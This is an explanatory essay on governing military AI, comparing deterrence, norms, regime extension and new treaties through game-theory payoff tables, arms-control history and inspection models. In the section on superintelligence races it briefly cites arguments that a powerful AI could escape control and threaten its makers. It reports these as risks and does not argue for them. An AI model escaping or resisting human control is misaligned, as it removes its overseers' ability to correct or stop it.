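# Choosing between deterrence, norms, existing regimes and a new treaty to govern military AI

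## What military AI is and the four ways of governing it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from aiming weapons to scheduling truck repairs. Definitions of artificial intelligence vary. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats the term as a catch-all for computing techniques that let machines solve problems that once required human thought, such as recognising objects or understanding speech. Armed forces have used such techniques for decades. In the 1990s the United States military fielded a program that planned the transport of personnel and supplies. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a study group at Harvard's Belfer Center, describes this as the military's first significant use of AI.

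Much of military AI is still of that kind. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres's summary of governments' views, lists intelligence analysis, command, cyber defence, logistics, maintenance and training among the applications. Weapons that choose their own targets are one part of military AI, but diplomats have spent most of their time on them. Guterres received views from 73 states when he asked about such weapons in 2024, and from 31 when he asked about the rest of military AI a year later. Bruun and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that states have better developed positions on autonomous weapons than on other military uses of AI.

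### Three uses of AI close to the decision to kill

AI could enter nuclear launch decisions through nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and order a response. Software might sift warning data, recommend a response or, at the extreme, launch weapons without human approval. The danger is that a false alarm could move through the system faster than people can question it. Guterres urged every state with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, make any decision to use them. According to the United Nations summary, some nuclear-armed states have gone further and committed to keeping people in control of the steps that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. The wider commitment matters because a president who gives the order may still be relying on information assembled by a machine.

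An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Public debate centres on drones that attack people. The sensors on such a drone search for anything that fits a predefined target profile, so the person who launched it may not know whom it will strike, when or where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in November 2026. With a remotely operated drone, by contrast, a pilot at a screen may make all the decisions. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI, since a simple sensor and a fixed trigger can be enough.

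A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. According to the Belfer Center group, Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to help find targets. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017, used image-recognition software to find and classify potential targets in large volumes of battlefield data. In each case a person can still reject a recommendation, but how much of a safeguard this is depends on how long the person has, what they can check, and whether they have got used to agreeing. Governments that replied to Guterres listed excessive trust in AI and shrinking time for decisions among their concerns. In practice, an officer who approves every recommendation in a few seconds is not far from the operator of an autonomous weapon, though the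 diplomatic talks put the two in different categories.

### The four strategies

A government that wants to limit uses like these can try to change the behaviour of others in four ways.

- Deterrence discourages an act by threatening costs (punishment) or by making the act unlikely to succeed (denial), so that a rival holds back because it expects to lose by going ahead.
- A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, which need not be legally binding, and it changes behaviour by making a breach embarrassing abroad and hard to defend at home.
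- Regime extension brings a new technology under a regime, meaning a standing set of rules, meetings and procedures that states already have, so that governments apply commitments they have already accepted to something new.
- A new treaty creates legal obligations that did not exist before, and a government accepts limits on itself in exchange for the same limits on others.

Diplomats work from a slightly different list. The Belfer Center group describes four options that government experts on autonomous weapons weighed: a new legal instrument, a non-binding declaration, an adaptation of existing instruments, or a statement that existing law is sufficient. A legal instrument is the treaty route, a declaration is a way to build a norm, and adaptation extends a regime. A statement that existing law is sufficient adds no rule, and several governments prefer it. Deterrence is not on the list,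 presumably because a state can practise it alone.

States can combine these strategies, and usually will. A treaty whose parties threaten sanctions against violators relies partly on deterrence. A norm can precede a treaty, and some governments told Guterres that agreed principles on military AI could later become legal commitments. The strategies can also conflict. A state that builds a large fleet of autonomous drones to deter its neighbour will find it harder to persuade that neighbour that such drones are disreputable.

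### Four kinds of harm

What a strategy can achieve depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. The most discussed harm is unlawful killing. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Critics doubt that a machine can make such judgements, but several governments told Guterres that some AI systems could make attacks more precise and so spare civilians.

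Another kind of harm is accidental escalation, in which a system malfunctions or misreads a situation, the other side takes it for an attack, and both sides' systems act too fast for anyone to sort it out. A further harm is spread, in which new users, including armed groups and criminals, acquire the capability. Spread is hard to stop because much of the underlying technology is civilian, and governments noted in their replies that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons that incorporate AI. The last harm is an arms race, in which each state builds because it expects its rivals to build. An arms race is expensive, and a government afraid of falling behind has a reason to cut short its testing.

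The strategies differ in which risks they reduce. Under deterrence, for example, a state might threaten to retaliate if a rival uses autonomous drones against its cities. The threat may well prevent a deliberate attack, because someone on the other side has to order one and can weigh the consequences. It does little about a drone that crosses the border because of a software fault, since no one chose that. The threat may give the rival a reason to test its software more carefully, but it could also turn the fault into a war, because the threatening state has promised to strike back and may not be able to tell an error from an order. An agreement to notify each other quickly of accidents would help with the stray drone but would not stop a deliberate attack.

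### Legal terms

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them in international law. Signing one usually signals only an intention to join. A state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament, and the treaty normally enters into force only when enough states have ratified it. It binds only its parties. A protocol is a treaty attached to another treaty. The main example here is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols on, among other things, mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state can belong to the CCW without accepting every protocol.

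Most arms treaties let a party lawfully withdraw after a period of notice, so withdrawal is not a violation. Under the CCW, that period is one year, or longer if the departing state is at war when the year ends.

A political declaration is a text that governments endorse without binding themselves in law. The United States led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. A government can endorse a declaration without ratification, and a later government can drop it just as easily.

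Customary law arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. It binds even states that never signed a treaty, with a narrow exception for those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. Much of international humanitarian law has this status, so it already applies to autonomous weapons. The dispute is over what it requires. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross regard human control and judgement as an implicit requirement of humanitarian law. The United States holds that these are useful guidance on how to comply, not existing requirements. If Austria is right, a new text would mostly spell out duties that all states already have, whereas on the American view it would create new duties, and only for states that accept them.

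### Where states decide, and how

The CCW has been the main forum for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Its 128 parties (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, 2026) decide by consensus, as does the group of government experts that has led the detailed work since 2017. The rule keeps the major military powers at the table because nothing can pass against their will, but it also lets any one party block a decision. The review conference of November 2026 ended with a mandate for two more years of expert work and no decision on whether the result will be binding. The experts' remit covers only "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which leaves out decision-support systems, where a human formally decides, and most of what AI might do in nuclear command.

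Every member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly and none has a veto, so the Assembly can adopt a resolution over the objections of great powers. In December 2025 it adopted one on autonomous weapons that the United States and Russia voted against. Such resolutions do not bind states, though the Assembly can use one to open treaty negotiations. The Assembly has also taken up military AI more broadly. In June 2026 it convened an exchange of views in Geneva, outside the CCW, which Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes as the first UN gathering on the topic. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests the exchange could become a permanent forum, but that this would be difficult because of the patchwork of rival initiatives and the reluctance of great powers to make norms together.

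At summits of willing states, a host government invites others to endorse a text. The best known are the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The host steers the drafting after regional consultations, and each state then decides whether to sign. The text is not binding and no state can veto it, so states that already agree can adopt it quickly. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of about 80 states signed the recommendations, according to Ermert's article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on the German technology site Heise. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), which summarises five of the regional consultations, found that many states would rather hold such discussions inside the United Nations.

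Talks between the great powers have no fixed membership or procedure, and only the two or three governments involved have a say. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This understanding covers two of the most important arsenals and required no conference. But it has no text for other states to join and no procedure for complaints, so its effect depends on whether later leaders honor it.

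### When to act

Any of these bodies can move too early or too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but no one could have foreseen the problems of air pollution or leaded petrol. Now everyone can see these effects, but change is very hard.

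Technologies become harder to change over time for two reasons. Other technologies come to depend on them, so changing one means changing many. Groups with an interest in keeping a technology also gather around it and resist control. For military AI, these groups would include the units trained on a system and the companies that sell it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, emphasizes this second, political reason.

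In response to the dilemma, Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices that they can correct quickly and cheaply if they turn out wrong, and to keep several options open. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument. Croy objects to the advice itself, because keeping a technology correctable costs money, and how much to spend depends on how bad the errors will be, which Collingridge says no one can predict. Croy also thinks the dilemma is too stark, since most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. For example, the electric car of 1990 was new, but people could forecast its effects far better than those of the car in 1908.

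Governments are divided along the same line. In their replies to Guterres, some called for a precautionary approach to military AI, while others warned against regulating prematurely. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, Chesterman (2026) notes that regulating too early holds back innovation or drives it to more permissive countries, while regulating too late leaves people exposed.

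Croy's point about degrees of knowledge helps distinguish the three uses. The dangers of letting a machine launch nuclear weapons are clear without years of field experience, so the case for waiting is weak, and Chesterman reports that a red line on AI in nuclear command appears to be gaining traction. Several armed forces already use decision-support systems, so a rule on them would have to change existing practice. Regulating autonomous drones may involve both halves of Collingridge's dilemma at once. Ukraine has used autonomous weapons, Chesterman writes, and many governments have quietly tolerated it out of sympathy for its cause, which lets the practice become established. Yet public information does not always show how much a human was involved in a particular strike. Military secrecy can keep outsiders short of evidence even as the use of these weapons becomes harder to change.

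## The first step: work out what rivals gain by breaking a limit

The choice between a threat, a norm and a treaty depends on what states stand to gain by cheating. The main question is whether a state would still want to break a limit if it were certain that its rival would keep to it. If so, trust will not remove its motive to cheat, and someone has to punish breaches or make them unprofitable. If not, the state will hold back as long as it is confident that its rival will too, and the task is to give both sides that confidence.

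Officials reasoned about rivals this way long before there was a theory for it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money to end up no better or worse off. The memorandum's writer concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the case in which neither side did.

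### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes that missing case hard to overlook. Suppose two states, A and B, can each hold back or build. A state gets T (temptation) if it builds while the other holds back, R if both hold back, P if both build, and S if it holds back alone. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. A's result comes first in each box.

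In a prisoner's dilemma, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| | B restrains itself | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building. Building is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

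In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0.

| | B restrains itself | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by doing whatever B does. Jervis explains the game with Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so a hunter would chase the rabbit only if he doubted that the others would stay.

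Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. Restraint gives A an average of 4p, and building gives 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. A therefore does at least as well by holding back when 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p is at least two-thirds. A state that is only 60% sure its rival will hold back will build, even though it would prefer that neither did.

Two states in a prisoner's dilemma will arm, and so will two states in an assurance game if they distrust each other, so an arms race does not show which game they are in.

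Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, advises analysts to consider two simpler possibilities first. In Deadlock, at least one state would rather both build than neither, so no agreement can benefit both. In Harmony, a state prefers to hold back whatever its rival does, so an agreement is unnecessary. Oye credits this advice to the political scientist Harrison Wagner, who argues in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Another possibility is Chicken, in which both sides fare worst if both build, and each hopes the other will back down.

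### How long restraint lasts in a prisoner's dilemma

States meet again, which changes the calculation. Suppose that A and B both start by holding back, and that each will build for good once it discovers that the other has cheated. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. If A holds back forever, it gets

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

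Now suppose that A starts building in secret and B finds out after k rounds. A gets T in each of those k rounds and P in every round after that, which adds up to

[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] / (1 − d).

Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k. Rearranged, the condition is

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the numbers in the first table, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. If B discovers the breach after one round, restraint lasts as long as d is at least 0.5. If discovery takes three rounds, d³ must be at least 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.79. If the temptation rises from 5 to 9, perhaps because the weapon turns out to be more useful than expected, the right-hand side becomes 6/8, or 0.75.

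| Smallest d at which restraint lasts | Breach found after 1 round | Breach found after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| T = 9 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

For a state with d = 0.6 and T = 5, lasting restraint is worth 7.5. Cheating is worth 6.5 if its rival finds out after one round, so the state has no reason to cheat. If the rival needs three rounds, cheating is worth about 10.3, so the state gains by cheating even though it is no more aggressive and the weapon is no better.

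The weight d reflects both patience and how likely the relationship is to last. A government that expects a war next year, or expects its rival's next president to abandon the agreement, has little reason to protect cooperation in later years. Each strategy can change a different part of the condition. Inspections shorten k, though whether anyone can inspect software is a separate problem. Sanctions and disgrace reduce T, as do good defences, because a secret fleet of drones is less useful if the other side can shoot it down.

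S does not appear in the condition because the condition only shows whether a state that is already cooperating would gain by cheating. S matters earlier, when a state decides whether it dares to cooperate first. Its absence may still seem odd, because Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma, the problem that many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe.

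Building for good is also a crude punishment, because one false alarm would end cooperation forever. A sensible government might instead retaliate for a while and then forgive, but this milder punishment hurts the cheater less, which raises the d that restraint requires. Governments face this trade-off because no court can enforce the agreement for them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers can make their claims checkable, notes that states generally rely on reciprocity to enforce arms control. Oye argues that reciprocity works only if a state can tell cooperation from cheating and can respond in kind.

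### Where reassurance is enough

In the assurance game, a state that is sure its rival will hold back has no reason to build. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 is enough to change a state's choice, even without a threat. A norm can do this by giving each side a reason to expect restraint from the other. Making lone restraint less harmful also helps. If better air defences raise S from 0 to 1, the required p falls from two-thirds to one-half. This is Jervis's point that states find it easier to trust when they can withstand being cheated.

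Promises alone may not be enough, however. In the table above, a state that secretly plans to build gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if it does not. It therefore wants its rival to trust it, and will promise restraint as readily as an honest state. Reassurance is more convincing when it would hurt a dishonest state more than an honest one. Patell and Guest (2026) discuss several such signals in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about powerful AI. One is "tying hands", for example by making a public commitment that a government could not break without damaging its reputation.

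In the prisoner's dilemma, the same reassurance achieves nothing. A state that is certain its rival will hold back gets 3 points for keeping the limit and 5 for breaking it, so it breaks it. For a norm to prevent this, embarrassment abroad and protest at home would have to take away more than 2 points when T = 5, and more than 6 when T = 9. Norms do sometimes carry penalties like that, but a government that relies on one in a prisoner's dilemma should be able to explain where the penalty comes from.

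### Arms race or assurance problem?

At the REAIM summit in February 2026, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves in comparison with adversaries. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported his remark and that neither the US nor China had signed. Mark Tsagas, a law lecturer at the University of East London, made the same case at more length. According to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*, a summary of his article, he thinks fear of aiding the enemy stops states from turning principles into rules.

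The fear is real, but it does not show that military AI is a prisoner's dilemma. Brekelmans describes the fear of holding back alone, and holding back alone is the worst result in both tables. Military AI is a prisoner's dilemma only if governments would build even if they were sure their adversaries would not. The refusal to sign is also weak evidence, since some delegates told reporters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitant.

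Philip Root reaches a similar diagnosis with a formal model of a race between the United States and China towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND, he starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play makes the competition worse in his model, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Repetition makes restraint possible, as in the calculation above, only if the victim of a breach can still punish it. If one breakthrough could settle the contest, there may be no later round in which to retaliate. But Root also finds that shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control, could create conditions for cooperation.

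In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) conclude from those dangers that the race to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, is a trust dilemma. Like people who favour a race, they assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but they argue that this makes racing extremely dangerous. A rival with nuclear weapons might attack before the project was finished, a system strong enough to defeat every army would threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people in command could overthrow their own government. Each state would then prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only because it expected the other to.

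They also give an example of how fragile that preference can be. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and considers that outcome just as bad. A government that cares only about survival would then build. Given the 10% risk of losing control, it would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too, well above the two-thirds in the table.

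Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, says that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, object to the idea of a race because AI has no finish line and talk of a race may increase the risks that both sides want to avoid. If there is no finish line, a lead is temporary and T in the tables is smaller than it looks. Talk of a race also lowers each side's estimate of p.

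Some evidence from the nuclear arms race suggests that governments misjudge which game they are in. The psychologist Scott Plous surveyed the United States Senate for *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985) to test whether the prisoner's dilemma fitted the superpowers. In *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), he proposed a "perceptual dilemma" instead. Both sides have the preferences of an assurance game, in that they prefer mutual reductions to every other result, but each believes that the other would most like to arm alone. Plous recommended a clear, time-limited series of disarmament steps so that each side could test its beliefs about the other. The evidence is indirect, however. The later paper included a survey of Australian and Israeli legislators, who had to guess what American and Soviet leaders wanted, and politicians anywhere have reasons to say that they favour disarmament.

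Much of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different technologies. The case for an assurance game is strongest when building a technology endangers the state that builds it. Katzke and Futerman do not extend their optimism to military AI as a whole. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because its military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart, so they suggest separate agreements for narrower systems such as autonomous drones.

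### The three uses compared

Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons is the closest of the three to an assurance game. It would give a state little advantage over a rival whose leaders make launch decisions themselves, and a false alarm could destroy both. Reassurance may be enough, and the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi was little more than that. But this could also be a case of Harmony, in which neither leader wanted to hand over the decision anyway. If so, neither gave anything up and the understanding changed little.

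Some states might see the gain from breaking a limit differently. Jervis contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which could wait and see because it was an island, with Austria, which had strong neighbours on every side and reacted to every disturbance. By the same logic, a nuclear state that can hide its submarines at sea has time for slow human decisions, while a state whose enemy could destroy its few missiles in minutes may want automation whatever its rival does.

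The game also changes as the limit gets wider. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes one proposal, from a dialogue between experts at the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing, to require a human decision before any AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's nuclear command. Neither government has adopted it. Such an attack could bring a real advantage in war, so T is higher. Both governments are also wary of restrictions that might slow their technological development.

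Autonomous drones look more like a prisoner's dilemma. A drone that keeps attacking when the enemy jams its radio link is useful against a rival without such drones, and it rarely endangers the country that launches it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of invented scenarios for testing AI models, includes one in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous strike drones, and classifies it as a prisoner's dilemma. The example shows how naturally the label fits, but it is not evidence about what real ministers want. Maas is more hopeful about limits on military AI. His 2019 article on lessons from nuclear weapons argues that established norms can slow the spread of such technology and that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control.

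For some states, autonomous drones may even be a Deadlock. A state with a small army that uses them to hold off a much larger one might rather both sides have drones than neither. A state with that preference would reject a mutual ban, but it might still accept a narrower limit, such as a ban on drones that target people by facial features.

For decision-support systems, what a rival gains by breaking a limit depends on the limit. A commander gains from a reliable list of targets whether or not the enemy's list is reliable, so careful testing is close to Harmony, although *GT-HarmBench* treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Giving officers enough time to check each recommendation is different, because the side that skips the checks can strike first. Its rival would also struggle to detect this, so k could be very large. Tsagas would probably consider this division too neat,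 since in his account states refused to endorse even principles that looked hard to resist.

### What the tables leave out

Real limits involve more than two states, and Oye explains that cooperation gets harder as their number grows. Suppose one state building is enough to spoil restraint for everyone in the assurance game. If a state is 90% sure that each of four rivals will hold back, and its doubts about them are independent, it is only about 66% sure that all four will, just below the two-thirds it needs. Only a handful of governments matter for nuclear launch, but many more actors matter for cheap drones, including armed groups that don't take part in conferences. Punishment also becomes harder to aim at one cheater, because a state that starts building in response threatens all the others.

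For the country behind, mutual restraint can mean staying behind for good, so its R may also be far lower than its rival's. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

A state also contains more than one player, and its preferences can change. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem, in which a signal that was honest when one president sent it may mean nothing under the next. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Jervis expects cooperation to be especially hard when a military-industrial complex makes arms valuable for their own sake. In the first table, if jobs and contracts raised P from 1 to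 4, the prisoner's dilemma would become a Deadlock.

Companies complicate this. Patell and Guest note that in the United States, companies seem to have a stronger motive and ability to develop powerful AI than the government does. A government can therefore restrain its own forces while firms go on developing technology that armies could use. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's achievement as part of American state power. A rival that thinks this way may count a new commercial model as a breach of the limit.

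Finally, governments have to guess the payoffs. When American officials argued about whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, but supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. They were arguing about S, and nobody could know its value. Uncertainty about military AI can make restraint easier. Patell and Guest argue that a rival unsure whether AI will ever bring decisive power needs less reassurance. Uncertainty can also make restraint harder. A government that thinks T is equally likely to be 5 or 9 should plan for an average of 7, which raises the smallest workable d from 0.5 to about 0.67 even if it catches breaches after one round. A cautious general staff may plan for 9.

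## The second step: check whether a limit could be kept and verified

A limit that would leave both sides better off can still fail if soldiers cannot keep to it in battle or if neither side can tell whether the other is complying. Several scholars have studied the history of arms control to find out which weapons governments managed to limit and why. Others have asked why governments so often refuse the inspections that would expose cheating.

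### Three tests of controllability

The law scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof have each listed traits to look for. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth summarise both lists and add their own test in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Watts uses six traits to judge whether a weapon tolerates or resists regulation. Effective weapons resist it, especially if they reach targets that nothing else can. So do weapons that armed forces have already built into their operations, and weapons whose wounds field hospitals know how to treat. Notoriety makes regulation easier, because public campaigns make a weapon harder to justify. Novelty can make regulation easier or harder. Disruptive weapons, which threaten to upset the existing order, often prompt powerful states to seek controls, but Watts thinks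 these efforts rarely succeed.

Crootof considers only bans. On her account, a ban has a better chance if:

- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering;
- its users cannot aim it at soldiers without endangering civilians;
- it has not proved its military or strategic value;
- other weapons can do the same job;
- the ban is narrow and clear about what it permits;
- an earlier treaty already covers the weapon, and new technology has not made the weapon more useful since;
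- advocacy groups and the public support the ban, though she calls this factor "far from decisive";
- enough states join, including the ones that make or use the weapon.

Scharre and Lamberth ask whether a limit is desirable and whether it is feasible. Governments find a limit desirable if they judge that the weapon's horribleness outweighs its military value. A limit is feasible if governments can agree on a clear line, keep to it, check that others do too, and bring in every state whose cooperation matters. Of the three tests, only theirs directly covers verification.

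Watts and Crootof agree that effectiveness is arguably the most important trait. Scharre and Lamberth give military value the same weight, and illustrate this by comparing nuclear weapons with chemical ones. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but states that have them keep them because nothing else is as effective. Most states have given up poison gas, even though it is still useful. The mere threat of it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which makes it hard to see, breathe and shoot. States hold back partly because they fear retaliation in kind. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre's 2023 article on the same test, cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that one side's violations of the laws of war almost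 always led to violations by the other.

Some limits fail because armed forces cannot keep them even when they want to. Before the First World War, the law of the sea required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler answered with the Blitz, and the restraint both sides had shown towards cities ended. A limit on autonomous weapons that a software fault could breach would have the same weakness.

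These tests explain past outcomes better than they predict new ones. They were derived from cases whose outcomes were already known, and some of those outcomes don't fit any consistent standard. Police forces use expanding bullets because they are less likely to pass through a person and hit a bystander, yet many states refuse to use them in war because of an 1899 declaration. Soldiers may not use tear gas on enemy soldiers, although riot police may use it on civilians. Bans also build on older bans, so a new technology is harder to ban if nothing like it has been banned before.

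A ban on all military AI fails these tests because armies would disagree about what it covered, whereas soldiers understood what "no gas" meant. Scharre and Lamberth compare such a ban to a hypothetical pledge in the late nineteenth century not to use industry in war. States did limit particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, and they could limit particular uses of AI in the same way.

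### Have great powers ever given up what they could not replace?

If military value matters most, a sceptic could go further and claim that no great power has ever given up a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. A government that believed this would first ask what its rivals could use instead.

Most of the weapons limits that states have accepted left them another way to do a similar job. States banned lasers designed to blind people permanently but kept "dazzlers" that blind for a moment. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but they kept missiles on aircraft and submarines. When they promised in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, their ground-based missiles could already reach the same targets. Chemical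 weapons are a harder case, since nothing else forces an army to wear masks, but the great powers that gave them up had nuclear weapons and plenty of ordinary explosives.

Missile defence and anti-satellite weapons come closest to contradicting the claim. Only missile defences could shield a city from a missile, but the superpowers strictly limited them by treaty in 1972. Those defences worked poorly, though, and the United States left the treaty 30 years later. Neither superpower built a large force of anti-satellite weapons, although they never managed to agree on a ban. Both had tested such weapons, so they had shown restraint without renouncing them.

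The claim therefore holds up, but partly because its terms are so vague that anyone can decide afterwards that a technology was not really powerful or that its substitute was ready. It also covers only giving something up completely, and many successful agreements did less than that. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, capped the tonnage of battleships without requiring any great navy to give them up.

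The question about substitutes is still useful for the three uses of AI. A state can readily substitute a human order for an automated nuclear launch, at least if it has time to give one. A remotely piloted drone is a poor substitute for an autonomous one where the enemy jams radio signals. Steering the drone through a fibre-optic cable avoids jamming, but the cable limits where it can go. More analysts could replace targeting software, but they would be slower.

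### What inspectors learn besides

The usual explanation for why rivals do not agree to limit their arms is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state can let the other side inspect it to show that it is not cheating. They argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors learn about more than the weapons they came to check. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack it.

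Their model has one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. Suppose a cheating state has a chance q of finishing its weapon in each round. If it finishes, everyone finds out at once. If it does not, its rival has a chance m of catching it anyway. Building costs c. Let L be the reward for compliance that the cheater loses once its rival knows, and let G be how much better off the finished weapon leaves it than punishment without the weapon would. With d as the weight on the next round, as before, the state keeps the deal if

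d[q + m(1 − q)]L ≥ dqG − c.

The left side is the chance that the cheating is discovered multiplied by the loss that follows. The right side is the expected gain from building, minus the cost. With the invented values d = 0.9, L = 10, G = 75 and c = 1, the rival needs at least a 23% chance of catching the cheater if q is 0.05. If q is 0.1, because the weapon is quicker to build, the rival needs about a 60% chance.

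This sets a minimum for how closely the rival must look. There is also a maximum, because closer inspection reveals more military secrets. Past some point the inspecting state would do better to attack with what it has learned than to keep the deal, and the inspected state will not open up that far. If the maximum m is 0.5, a deal on the slow weapon is possible, since it needs only 23%, but a deal on the fast one is not. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection exposed no secrets, some level of it would support a deal however great the temptation to cheat.

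The main example is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections could not reassure the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it needed to know that Germany was still weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered battleships, which spies could count from outside the shipyard.

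The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending resulted from fear of inspection. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases to cover different periods and weapons, and in each one they found officials worrying about what inspectors might learn. This is good evidence that the problem is common. They also claim that it explains a substantial share of all failures to control arms, which is an extrapolation from these cases.

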